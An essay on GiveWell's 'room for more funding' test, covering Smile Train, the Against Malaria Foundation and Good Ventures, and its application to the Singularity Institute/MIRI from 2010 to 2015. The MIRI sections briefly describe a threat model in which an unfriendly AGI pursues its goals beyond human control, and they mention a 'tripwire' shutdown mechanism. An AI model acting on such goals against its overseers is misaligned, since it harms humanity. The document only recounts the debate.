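# Room for more funding: GiveWell's test applied to AI safety organizations

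## What room for more funding means and how GiveWell estimates it

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, mostly health programs in poor countries. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded it in 2007. It judges possible grants on four criteria: evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, transparency and "room for more funding." The last criterion concerns what a marginal donation brings about, meaning the next dollar rather than the dollars a charity already has. GiveWell has also phrased it as "what would happen if this charity didn't receive my donation?" AI safety organizations later faced the same question, from GiveWell's interview with the Singularity Institute to the grants that the funder Open Philanthropy made to that institute under its later name, MIRI.

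Charities often have diminishing returns. For example, a vaccination program that has already reached the villages near the road will pay more to reach the next one. *Room for more funding*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that in such cases a charity's average achievement per dollar spent overstates what new money will do.

A charity's funding gap is the money it could use well over some period, minus what it holds and what it expects to receive anyway. In *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019), GiveWell calculated the three-year gap for each charity it recommended. A donor's bar is the minimum good per dollar that the donor will accept, which depends on what else the money could do. A charity's room for more funding is the amount it can take in before the next dollar falls below that bar.

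### Why a good charity may have no use for more money

Smile Train pays for operations on children born with a cleft lip or palate. In 2009 its website carried charts that priced a surgery at $250, so a reader could conclude that each further $250 would buy one more. In *Smile Train* (2009), GiveWell compared the charts with the charity's tax filing. Smile Train had spent about $85 million in a year in which it reported 90,000 to 95,000 surgeries, or roughly $900 for each. Less than half of its spending paid directly for surgeries. It spent another $23.6 million on free materials about cleft conditions and gave some of the rest to other cleft charities, including a few that flew American surgeons abroad, an approach the charts had presented as too expensive.

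The GiveWell author asked Smile Train in 2006 why it did not put all its money into the $250 surgeries. Smile Train cited a "doctor shortage". It was already paying for as many of these operations as local surgeons could perform, and it had money left over. GiveWell thought it was sensible to pass the surplus on, but objected that donors believed they were buying surgeries.

The evidence for the shortage is partly second-hand, and one donor disputed it in the comments under the post. The donor wrote that more money did mean more children treated, and that a surgery also needs training and equipment. Those needs do add to the cost of a surgery, but they don't show that another dollar would lead to more surgeries. Smile Train's own conduct is better evidence. It later wanted to make unrestricted grants to Operation Smile, a rival it had accused of inventing surgeries, and GiveWell could make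 little sense of this unless the core program had run out of room for more funding. Smile Train's president also conceded that countries such as Somalia and Haiti had too few surgeons to meet the need. The surgeries themselves may still have been excellent value.

GiveWell notes that a program may be limited by political support or the number of suitable patients, as well as by a shortage of surgeons. In other cases, someone else can already pay for the work. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort as a whole had no room for more funding, because the Japanese government could afford the best response possible. It reached no firm conclusion about Haiti in 2010. The need there was dire, but donors had given more than $560 million, many of the worst obstacles were logistical, and GiveWell thought the large number of nonprofits might be making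 matters worse.

Earmarking a gift for a charity's most promising program may not increase spending on that program, because the charity can shift its other funds. Suppose a charity plans to spend $10 million of unrestricted money, half on surgery and half on education, and a donor gives $1 million for surgery alone. The charity can put the gift toward surgery, move $1 million of its own money to education, and perform the same operations it had already planned. It has honored the restriction, but the donor has in effect paid for education. Economists call such money fungible. A large foundation can sometimes avoid the problem by giving enough to make a project happen that otherwise would not, but individual donors rarely can. GiveWell therefore advises them to consider what the whole organization will do with more money.

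### From three checks to scenario analysis

*Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"* sets out the three checks GiveWell relied on in its early years. GiveWell first tried to gain confidence in the organization as a whole by examining activities that made up more than half of its budget. Many large charities failed here because they could not explain what they did across the organization. GiveWell then looked at the accounts to see whether the charity was big enough to absorb a substantial sum, whether its spending was growing, and in which programs. Very low assets suggested instability, while very high assets suggested that the charity was piling up reserves because it could not spend the money productively. GiveWell did not rule a charity out over a single bad answer.

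The remaining check, asking the charity what it would do with more money, turned out to be the hard one. In its first grant application, GiveWell asked what a significant increase in funding would allow the charity to do that it otherwise could not. The answers were mostly unhelpful. Charities tended to tell a funder what they thought it wanted to hear, and they often guessed wrong. GiveWell also could not expect many applicants to rule themselves out, since it almost never met a charity that said it had enough money.

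In late 2009, GiveWell began asking charities to describe what they would do at several different levels of total unrestricted funding, a method it calls scenario analysis. Charities have to give specific plans, so GiveWell can check a year or two later how much funding arrived and whether the activities matched the plan for that level. VillageReach, a health-logistics charity, showed room for several million dollars over six years. By early 2011, donors had met its short-term need, leaving room for about $1.4 million over the next several years. In late 2010, GiveWell found that the Nurse-Family Partnership, another charity it rated highly, had only a very long-term need for more money. Scenario analysis takes both GiveWell and the charity a lot of time, so GiveWell kept it for charities that already looked promising and used the simpler checks for the rest.

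### The Against Malaria Foundation, 2011 to 2015

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) buys insecticide-treated bednets for mass distribution. GiveWell made AMF its top recommendation in late 2011, which led donors to give AMF $10.6 million over the next two years. AMF could not spend most of this money. In November 2013, GiveWell announced in *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status* that it would stop recommending AMF until AMF had committed most of its funds.

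The money had made it harder for AMF to place its nets. When GiveWell first ranked AMF at the top, its largest distribution had been 270,000 nets with a nonprofit partner; now it had enough money for about 4 million. To place that many, it had to negotiate with national malaria programs, which could also turn to much larger funders. AMF demanded unusually detailed reporting and preferred not to pay for shipping and other costs besides the nets, yet in many countries it could cover only part of what was needed. GiveWell judged that another few million dollars would make placing nets harder still, since AMF would have to find more distributions. A gift of $30 to $40 million might have made it easier, because AMF could then have supplied a whole country alone. The value of extra money to AMF therefore did not simply decline as the amount grew.

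GiveWell still believed that the world was short of bednets and that AMF was outstanding, but the global shortage did not mean that AMF had room for more funding. AMF disagreed with much of the analysis. It replied that it could distribute all the nets it could buy if it tolerated theft, and that it owed it to its donors to wait. Giving What We Can kept AMF on its own list, and its *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) said that the group and GiveWell disagreed less than it seemed. In 2014 AMF committed most of its money to distributions in Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), and GiveWell restored the recommendation.

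By 2015 the sums at stake had grown so much that a single figure for each charity's room for more funding was no longer enough. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was ready to give tens of millions of dollars to GiveWell's top charities. In *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015), GiveWell sorted the funding gaps by what the money would do and how likely the charity was to need it. AMF's gaps were as follows.

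| Type of gap | Meaning | AMF's gap in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-relevant | Money that helps the organization grow or learn, beyond paying for more of its present work | $6.5 million |
| Execution level 1 | What GiveWell expects the charity to need in the coming year; with less, lack of money will more likely than not hold it back | $43.8 million |
| Execution level 2 | The further amount that brings the chance of not running short to about 80 percent | $24.0 million |
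| Execution level 3 | The further amount that brings that chance to about 95 percent | $24.0 million |

There was also an incentive gap. GiveWell wanted every top charity to receive at least $1 million, whatever its rank, to give other organizations a reason to try to meet GiveWell's criteria.

The percentages are the chances that a given dollar will matter within the year. AMF's capacity-relevant, level 1 and level 2 gaps added up to about $74 million. With that much, AMF would have a 20 percent chance of running short, so any further dollar had at most a 20 percent chance of being useful in the coming year. The last dollar of level 3 had only about a 5 percent chance. GiveWell therefore began to rank funding gaps instead of charities. It estimated that the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, did about half as much good per dollar as AMF, yet it ranked that charity's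 level 1 gap above AMF's level 3 gap. Deworm the World, which GiveWell considered as strong as AMF leaving aside room for more funding, came third for individual donors because Good Ventures was about to fill its most valuable gaps.

The main figure for AMF came from a subtraction. AMF was actively negotiating five deals in four countries, worth $70.4 million, and could continue with them only if it held the money. It had $18.5 million and expected another $1.6 million by the end of January 2016 from donors whom GiveWell had not influenced:

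$70.4 million − ($18.5 million + $1.6 million) = $50.3 million

GiveWell counted the first $6.5 million of this as capacity-relevant, because it would take AMF into a fifth country with a fifth partner and provide evidence about whether AMF could expand. The other $43.8 million was level 1. The weak point in the subtraction is the $70.4 million, which counts deals that AMF had not closed. AMF had reached no new distribution agreements in 2015. GiveWell acknowledged this and called the money a reasonable bet. It recommended that Good Ventures give $22.8 million, leaving about $27.5 million. It expected other donors to give only about $15 million to all its top charities, so it recommended that individual donors give to AMF.

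### Room depends on the bar

A charity's room for more funding depends on how cost-effective a donor requires its programs to be. GiveWell (2021) illustrated this with three imaginary opportunities, measured in multiples of the good done by giving cash directly to very poor households. Two malaria programs could each use $5 million at eight times the value of cash, and a cash program could use $20 million at one times. The total room is $10 million for a donor who requires at least eight times the value of cash, and $30 million for a donor who accepts one times. Real figures for 2019 followed the same pattern. GiveDirectly, which hands out cash, could have used over $450 million more across three years, while the most urgent gap at AMF was $36 million, at an estimated 17 times the value of cash.

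GiveWell moves the bar as its resources change. In 2021 it expected to have $560 million but to find only $450 million of opportunities good enough to fund, and it chose to carry money into the next year rather than spend it all on weaker ones. It attributed the gap more to a shortage of researchers than to a shortage of good programs, so the room for more funding it reported depended partly on how much research it could do. By 2026 it had a research team of 79 and was setting the bar where it expected to be able to fund everything it found above it. Early that year it lowered the bar from eight times its benchmark to six. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the change might lead to about $90 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made.

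Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (2026) that calling a charity "full" makes no sense, because almost any project can absorb more money somehow. He would rather talk about price, meaning that a donor can still do good by giving to the charity, but less per dollar. This seems right as a description, but it means the evaluator has to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do. "No room" remains a useful shorthand among donors who share a minimum standard of cost-effectiveness.

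### Why a large donor may leave part of a gap open

In 2015 Good Ventures could have filled all the important funding gaps at GiveWell's top charities, but GiveWell advised it not to. *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) argued that if one foundation always paid for everything, other donors would learn to avoid whatever the foundation liked, an effect economists call crowding out. Tens of millions of dollars a year from individuals might then go elsewhere, and GiveWell thought this support could grow a great deal.

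GiveWell considered three ways for Good Ventures and individual donors to share the cost. Good Ventures could wait until individuals had given and then fill whatever gaps remained, which GiveWell called "funging". This would close every gap, but an individual's gift would only save Good Ventures money, and GiveWell would have to tell donors so. Good Ventures could instead match individual gifts dollar for dollar, which rewards giving but lets individuals decide how much each charity gets, even if the amounts fit the charities' needs badly. The third option was for Good Ventures to commit in advance to a fixed share. GiveWell chose the third, which it called "splitting", and admitted that it was far from ideal.

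The rule set the recommendation at the larger of two sums. The first was $24.9 million, the total of the gaps that GiveWell thought someone must fill (the capacity-relevant and incentive gaps). The second was $44.4 million, half of the $88.8 million total for all gaps that were clearly better than cash transfers and suited to individual donors. The recommendation was therefore $44.4 million, and leaving the other half unfilled did not imply doubt about the charities.

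In *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, a series of posts critical of this policy, Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued that the foundation should not worry about crowding out at all. Donors who find a charity already funded will give to their next choice, he reasoned, and since their first choice was the same as the foundation's, their next is probably decent too. He concluded that Good Ventures should fill the top charities' funding gaps completely if they were a better use of money than whatever it would fund last, and give them nothing if they were worse. Karnofsky had tentatively guessed that they were better. GiveWell estimated that about $3,500 to AMF saved a child's life, and Hoffman said that leaving the gap open preserved that opportunity for small donors while more children died of malaria.

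He continued this argument in a shorter summary, *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He wrote that it was needlessly adversarial to treat other donors as people who might take advantage when none of them had done so. He also argued that if the aim was for each donor to give a fair share, a foundation with billions should give more than 80 percent rather than half. He called the result "funding gap theater".

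GiveWell had already explained that it chose 50 percent because it wanted a figure that plainly did not follow from a forecast of what individuals would give. A share that moved with their giving would bring back the bad incentive. This explanation answers the charge of arbitrariness better than it answers the dilemma, which depends on where displaced money goes. If individuals would have given to something nearly as good, Hoffman is right and leaving the gap open was a waste. GiveWell's policy makes sense if many of them would have given less, or given to much weaker causes. Splitting also failed to remove the incentive entirely. Hoffman reports that the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that a gap left open one year adds to the charity's measured need the next, and so draws more money from the foundation. Good Ventures dropped the rule in 2016 and began giving to the top charities from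 a budget that did not depend on the size of their gaps.

### How GiveWell uses the test in 2025 and 2026

GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, over twice what it committed in 2025, and says it could probably grant more in 2027 if it had the money (*Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, 2026). Its grant reports still consider room for more funding, now by estimating what other funders will do. In August 2025, GiveWell granted AMF $9.6 million to distribute nets in Ituri, a province of the DRC, partly because "the funding gap is real" (GiveWell, 2026). The Global Fund, the large international funder of malaria programs, had never committed to Ituri and was cutting its budget after the United States reduced foreign aid. GiveWell estimated a 5 percent chance that anyone else would fund the nets and lowered its cost-effectiveness estimate slightly to account for it.

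In May 2026 GiveWell approved the largest grant in its history, $276 million to AMF for bednets across the DRC, of which $212 million came from Coefficient Giving (2026), formerly Open Philanthropy. The grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but in *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) GiveWell estimates that it will add only about 46 million to the number people would otherwise have received. GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend about $115 million on delivering nets, money it would have spent on both buying and delivering them without the grant. Even after this discount, GiveWell rates the grant at about 16 times its benchmark, well above the bar of six. The first uncertainty GiveWell lists is that other funders may give less now that it is the main funder of bednets in the country.

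## The Singularity Institute, 2010 to 2012: could it use more money, and should it get any?

The Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit that worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a computer far more intelligent than people in every way that matters. Its staff expected such a machine to be too powerful for anyone to stop it from pursuing its goals. Most possible goals leave out nearly everything people value, so they thought an AGI would probably wipe out humanity unless its designers took great care to make it "Friendly", with goals that fit what people want. The institute hoped to work out how to do this, and perhaps to build a Friendly AI itself. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had attracted many of its supporters through long series of essays on rationality.

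Some of these supporters also followed GiveWell and asked what it thought of the institute. Holden Karnofsky first answered in June 2010, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*. He wrote that artificial intelligence carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, though he knew it only from two blogs and from talking to its president, Michael Vassar. He did not discuss whether the institute could use more money.

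### The February 2011 interview

Room for more funding came up eight months later, when Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's program for visiting fellows, and published the notes. Murray said the institute spent about $500,000 a year. Its four full-time employees earned about $226,000 between them, and the fellows program cost about $15,000 a month. Over the previous year the institute had brought in $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, made a small profit.

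Karnofsky asked whether much more funding would lead to much more activity. Murray said that the institute had no immediate plans for more funding, but mentioned some possible uses. Vassar wanted to start a group of experts to make sense of research on confusing subjects such as nutrition, though the group might not be part of the institute. The institute was also considering better living and working space. Once it had the right groundwork and team, a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year. In the meantime, Murray thought a slight surplus was useful because it would let the institute pay for conferences or hire good people when it met them.

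On these figures, the institute had no funding gap in 2011, since its income covered its spending with up to $200,000 left over. The large project could use money, but it first needed a theory and a team, much as Smile Train needed surgeons to perform more surgeries.

The surplus depended on Thiel, however. Without his gift, the institute would have brought in $250,000 to $450,000, less than it was spending. It could therefore have little use for new donors and still need the ones it had. The institute was not asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors, so Karnofsky wondered whether to tell existing ones that it was a "hold", meaning that current donors should continue and others should not start, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give.

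He did not answer this in the interview, and his doubts had little to do with the budget. He accepted many of the institute's controversial premises but saw no sign that it had the right team. Few people with relevant expertise had endorsed it, and it had not succeeded at anything that many others had tried and failed to do. He suggested that it prove itself with publications, patents or commercial products such as translation software. Murray replied that the institute was trying to publish in academic journals, but that releasing knowledge useful for building any AGI could work against its mission.

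The institute cited Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of its donors, as an impressive supporter, and Karnofsky spoke to him in May. Tallinn said the institute seemed to have enough funding for what it was doing (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, edited transcript). He thought more money should go into a larger search for answers, especially for tools that would make AGI safer, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so doing nothing seemed much worse than starting too early.

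Tallinn thus agreed with Murray about the present and had a clearer idea of what new money should buy. But he did not estimate what a larger search would cost or say who would carry it out, and he admitted he knew little about the institute's research. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would turn out to be useful concepts. If they did not, a larger search might be aimed at the wrong thing.

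### The dispute over the 2011 fundraiser

In December 2011 the institute set out to raise $100,000. When it announced the fundraiser on LessWrong, the forum where many of its supporters met, a reader advised donors to look at the GiveWell interview first. Louie Helm, the institute's director of development since September, replied that it was a lie to call it an interview with the institute. According to Helm, Karnofsky himself had chosen to interview Murray because both came from New York, Murray knew nothing about the plans or finances, and nobody in charge had seen the notes before publication. Luke Muehlhauser, the new executive director, said more mildly that Murray's answers had represented the institute badly and were now old, and that the institute had since published a strategic plan and a list of future projects.

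Karnofsky replied that he had written to Vassar to ask whom he should meet, and Vassar had put him in touch with Murray. Another person connected with the institute and one of its donors had sat in on the conversation. Murray had then commented on the notes and asked Karnofsky to send them to Vassar and to Amy Willey, the chief operating officer. Both sent corrections, which Karnofsky included. Helm thanked him and admitted he had known none of this.

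Karnofsky's published notes support his account. A margin comment quotes an email in which Willey gave the institute's 2009 gross receipts as $631,794 and expected the 2010 figure to be higher. Two of the institute's leaders had therefore reviewed the notes, and afterwards the notes still included the statement that it had no immediate plans for more money.

GiveWell had almost never met a charity that said it had enough money, so an answer like Murray's deserves more weight than a denial made during a fundraiser. But Murray did not run the institute, and the answer was rough and ten months old. The institute's leadership had changed since then, and its needs might have changed too. Donors lacked the kind of scenario analysis GiveWell asked of other charities, with specific plans for different levels of funding.

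The list that Muehlhauser recommended did not show what an additional donation would make possible, even if it described the institute's work accurately. Its first item was to hold the next Singularity Summit, but one reader pointed out that the Summit generally paid for itself, so an extra dollar would not decide whether it took place. The second item was a new website. Karnofsky offered to hold another conversation about room for more funding and publish the notes. In January 2012 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that the institute's representatives had since implied that it did have room, but had shown no interest in explaining this to him in detail.

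### The critique of May 2012

By then GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving opportunity, so GiveWell could no longer say that the institute was outside its scope. On May 11, 2012, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. His objections were mainly to the institute's arguments and competence, and had little to do with whether it could use more money.

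Karnofsky raised three objections to the institute's arguments. First, he thought that even an AGI whose designers had done their best to make it Friendly would be extremely dangerous, because they would have to get a complicated theory right without testing it. Second, he argued that the institute had overlooked the difference between an "agent", which acts to reach a goal, and a "tool" such as Google Maps, which shows a person an answer to use or ignore. Third, he thought the institute's picture of the future was so specific that its theory would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He concluded that the work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would increase the risk of extinction. If he was right, the fact that the institute could use more money was not a reason to give it any.

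Karnofsky's doubts about the organization would have mattered even to a donor who accepted its mission. The institute's work had no successful precedent, so he had to rely heavily on his impression of its people. He found that they believed themselves unusually rational but lacked the achievements to show for it. They seemed to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning when they could have improved their own arguments. The institute's strategic plan contained few measurable goals beyond ones such as designing a new website and publishing more papers. Its stated purpose was to develop Friendly AI or the theory behind it, but its staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky was writing popular books.

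The institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, equal to about 22 percent of that year's $541,080 budget. Karnofsky took this as a major failure of hiring or financial controls and found the institute's public explanation inadequate. He had a better impression of the new leadership. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, agreed with much of what Karnofsky wrote about the institute's past competence.

In his summary, Karnofsky wrote that, given the institute's current finances, he thought withholding money was probably better for its mission than donating. He still found the case for giving the institute some funding stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. This is a judgment about the marginal donation, but he gave no figures for the institute's current income, reserves or plans. His main reason for withholding money was that it would give the institute an incentive to improve.

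### Whether a tiny chance is enough

Many supporters told Karnofsky that these doubts were unimportant, because even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction would make the institute the best charity available. He regarded this argument as a case of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an absurdly large reward for a small payment, and anyone who simply multiplies the reward by its probability has to pay.

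He had explained his objection in comments under the GiveWell post in August 2010. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers, but he had no sense of the institute's probability of success, except that it seemed very low. He could not name a figure that he was sure the true probability exceeded, and he thought it would be foolish to invest merely because he could not assign a number small enough to rule it out.

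Nick Beckstead, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, disagreed. He pointed out that a vote in an American swing state may have about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody thinks that voting in an important election means falling for a mugging. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, even counting only people alive at the time. An effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving this would therefore save seven:

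70,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 7 expected lives

Beckstead added that people can often be confident that a probability is above some low threshold without being able to state it exactly. This is a good answer to people who dismiss probabilities just because they are small, but it does not show whether the institute passed the threshold. Karnofsky accepted that someone who gave the institute more than a 0.01 percent chance of success could reasonably reach a different conclusion from his.

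The institute's leaders did not rely on the tiny-chance argument either. Murray had rejected it in the interview, and Muehlhauser later wrote that the institute thought its chance of having a large impact was more than tiny. During the fundraiser dispute, Carl Shulman, who had worked on the institute's academic papers, pointed out that enormous stakes raise the value of everything that reduces the risk of extinction, including other organizations' work. A donor who accepts that the stakes are enormous therefore still has to find the most effective organization.

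### Holding the money back

Karnofsky suggested a donor-advised fund for donors determined to support the reduction of extinction risks. With such a fund, a donor gives money to an account at a public charity now and recommends grants from it later. He proposed that one person set up a fund for several donors, with "existential risk" in its name, so that organizations would know the money was available. He did not accept that a donor should support an organization because it was the only one working on an important problem. In effect, he was judging a donation now against what a better organization might do with the money later.

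The obvious risk is that no better organization appears. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, asked Karnofsky how likely a good enough organization was to form within five or ten years if the institute's donors followed his advice. The answer matters because waiting would be harmful if the danger is near or the existing group falls apart in the meantime.

Muehlhauser responded to the critique at length in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He first objected that the charity holding a donor-advised fund did not have to follow the donor's recommendations, but after looking into it he agreed that the large providers were unlikely to refuse. His better argument was that the institute would be easier to reform than to replace, because it had already gathered donors, public attention and people with experience of an unusual problem. He also explained that the institute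 had put so much effort into building a community because a Friendly AI research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough talented people who cared about the problem, and until recently it had had neither.

This was the clearest account yet of what more money could do, and it fits Murray's estimate from 2011. It also suggests that the value of extra money would not decline smoothly. As with the Against Malaria Foundation in 2013, a few hundred thousand dollars might change little, while several million could make a new kind of work possible if the institute could also find the researchers.

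Muehlhauser and Karnofsky also held the institute to different standards. Muehlhauser argued that it could do some kinds of work on AI risk more efficiently than any other group. Yudkowsky likewise chose not to argue about charities that did not work on extinction risks. Karnofsky replied that he compared the institute with every organization that asked for donations, and that he expected more of an organization with a broad mission because its results are harder for outsiders to check. Tallinn had counted only two to five groups in the world concerned with AGI safety. An organization could be the best of these and still fall short of the standard set by GiveWell's top charities.

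The theft led to one small, concrete request for money. A commenter asked why no outside accountant audited the institute's books. Muehlhauser answered in the comments on his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that an audit would require donations, because the institute first had to pay a bookkeeper to put its records in order. He promised to honor any gift earmarked for the audit. However, he was already interviewing bookkeepers, so such a gift may have just freed up money for other uses.

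### Whether the improvements needed the money

Muehlhauser also posted a long list of recent improvements, such as consolidated bank accounts that several people now checked regularly. Yudkowsky added that these improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. He argued that if everyone had waited for the institute to improve before giving, it would never have improved.

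One reader doubted this because the improvements had come several years after funding increased. The reader suspected that unused money had attracted both the thieves and, later, the talented staff, and asked whether the institute was held back mainly by a lack of resources or of competence.

Muehlhauser disagreed with Yudkowsky too. He replied that many of the changes had cost very little, and that others had cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. In a comment under Karnofsky's critique, he wrote that a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping were advice from *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that money had not been the barrier to many of them. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

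Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of funding. He had known that he could not run the organization, and the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. He said donations had kept the institute going long enough to find Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become executive director. This more modest claim is plausible, and it resembles what GiveWell would later call capacity-relevant funding, because the money gave the institute a chance to become a better organization. But capacity-relevant funding starts from a plan for growth, and the institute seems to have found its new director largely by luck. The episode shows that spare money can help an organization improve, but it gave a donor in 2012 little reason to expect the same result again.

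Yudkowsky also thought that Karnofsky's critics and supporters should not judge his research by his management. He told readers who doubted his ability to find good mathematical problems to instead fund the Center for Applied Rationality, which the institute was helping to launch.

### What Karnofsky revised in 2016

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from a skeptic to an advocate of supporting work on the risks of advanced AI. He gave the details in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

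Karnofsky's most important change of mind was about why experts had been silent. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists had strong arguments against the institute that they weren't bothering to make, probably including the difference between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning and came to think that most of their colleagues had not considered the question. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book whose message seemed to Karnofsky very close to the institute's. Karnofsky had expected researchers to ignore or attack it, but it drew a lot of favorable attention, and none of the researchers he saw criticizing it used his argument about tools. He now saw a greater risk that tools would be harder to build than agents, partly because of progress in reinforcement learning, which trains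 a system by rewarding its actions.

Karnofsky also became less insistent on feedback loops, meaning repeated chances to try something, see how it works and adjust. In the history of philanthropy and science, he had found more successes than he expected by people who relied mainly on careful reasoning. He still refused to bet on tiny probabilities, but he had learned that key staff at the institute, by then called MIRI, expected to be able to argue that the probabilities were fairly high. He also thought MIRI had improved its operations, particularly its focus.

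Karnofsky did not revisit his advice to withhold money. MIRI's improvement fits both Yudkowsky's view that donations had given it time and Karnofsky's view that pressure from donors would help it. Karnofsky's revisions made MIRI's work seem more deserving of support, but he did not estimate how much more money MIRI could use. Open Philanthropy had to face that question when it made a grant to MIRI the same year.

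## MIRI, 2013 to 2020: growth plans, a new funder and a partly filled gap

In 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and made technical research its main work. It also sold the Singularity Summit. Its researchers concentrated on "Agent Foundations", a highly theoretical program on how a machine could reason reliably, including about itself. Salaries became most of the budget, so MIRI's room for more funding was easier to describe than it had been in 2011. It depended mostly on how many good researchers MIRI could find and how much they would cost.

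### The 2015 fundraiser

For several summers MIRI had run matching fundraisers, in which large donors pledged money on condition that smaller donors gave too. In July 2015 MIRI dropped the practice, citing doubts from GiveWell and the writer Ben Kuhn. It acknowledged that most of its large donors were happy to give whether or not anyone matched them. In place of matching, MIRI (2015) published five fundraising targets and described what it would do if it reached each one. It had three researchers and enough money to hire two more that summer and operate for about a year after that.

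| Target | What MIRI planned to do |
|---|---|
| $250,000, "continued growth" | Hire one to three more researchers, for a team of six to eight |
| $500,000, "accelerated growth" | Expand to about ten core researchers and start side projects, such as hiring one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science |
| $1.5 million | Employ someone to recruit top mathematicians from around the world, and make more competitive job offers |
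| $3 million | Improve equipment, host conferences and programming tournaments, and start to lengthen the runway |
| $6 million | Build another research team to work on the problem from a different angle |

Nate Soares, the executive director, announced in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015) that MIRI had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than in any earlier fundraiser. The total passed the $500,000 target but was less than half of $1.5 million.

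The list resembled GiveWell's scenario analysis, and Karnofsky had never got anything like it from MIRI. But it covered only one campaign rather than all of MIRI's funding, and MIRI wrote it for prospective donors. MIRI also named no amount that would be enough. Soares invited anyone curious about plans beyond $6 million to email him.

The list did contain one limit, which MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) put at about ten core researchers, the most MIRI could reach soon without a major increase in recruitment. Half a million dollars would pay for that many. Any further money would have to go into recruitment or work outside the core program, and its effect on the research was harder to predict. In September 2016, a year after passing the $500,000 target, MIRI had seven research staff.

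### Whether the field still needed small donors

By then AI safety had attracted much larger sums. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. For comparison, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, at about $1 million each, though MIRI spent $1.65 million that year. FLI invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of Musk's money. MIRI won $299,310, including $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project on the implications of advanced AI.

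Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the program. Nearly 300 teams had applied, and after reading the first round of proposals, Open Philanthropy concluded that FLI would have to reject promising ones with only $6 million. The extra money was enough to fund every proposal the review panel judged among the strongest, and FLI announced 37 projects. Musk had capped his contribution from the start and seemed unlikely to raise it, so Open Philanthropy thought the program was very unlikely to fund the additional projects otherwise. It thought some of them were fairly likely to have found another funder, but accepted this because it also wanted to keep talented applicants from giving up on the subject after a rejection.

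Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty GiveWell had when it asked charities what they would do with more money, because FLI, its source of information, was also raising funds. FLI estimated the number of high-quality proposals from a poll of reviewers, but when Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. It still found a limited funding gap. The program was short of money at $6 million, but about $7.2 million was enough to fund all the work that met the panel's standard.

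MIRI argued that its donors should give soon. In *MIRI Fundraiser* (2015), Soares wrote that he would very likely take $10 million that day over $20 million in five years. Doubling money in that time requires a return of almost 15 percent a year. He expected very large funders to enter the field within five years, which would make money easier to find. He also wanted MIRI to grow while researchers were still deciding how to approach the problem.

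A reader asked whether this meant that MIRI had enough money to run and to grow, but not to grow even faster, "and you call that a need". Another commenter said that it did, but that Soares had not used the word "need". The case for donating therefore depended on the value of growing faster. If large funders are expected later, that is a reason to give early only if they will arrive too late to pay for the same growth. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI the following year.

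Andrew Critch, who had recently joined MIRI, thought the new money made MIRI more necessary. In *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*, written at the end of 2015, he worried that academics would take research they already wanted to do and make it fit the description of a safety grant. He saw almost nobody outside MIRI looking for problems that others had missed. This is a reason to value MIRI's approach, but he gave no examples of poorly chosen projects among the new grants.

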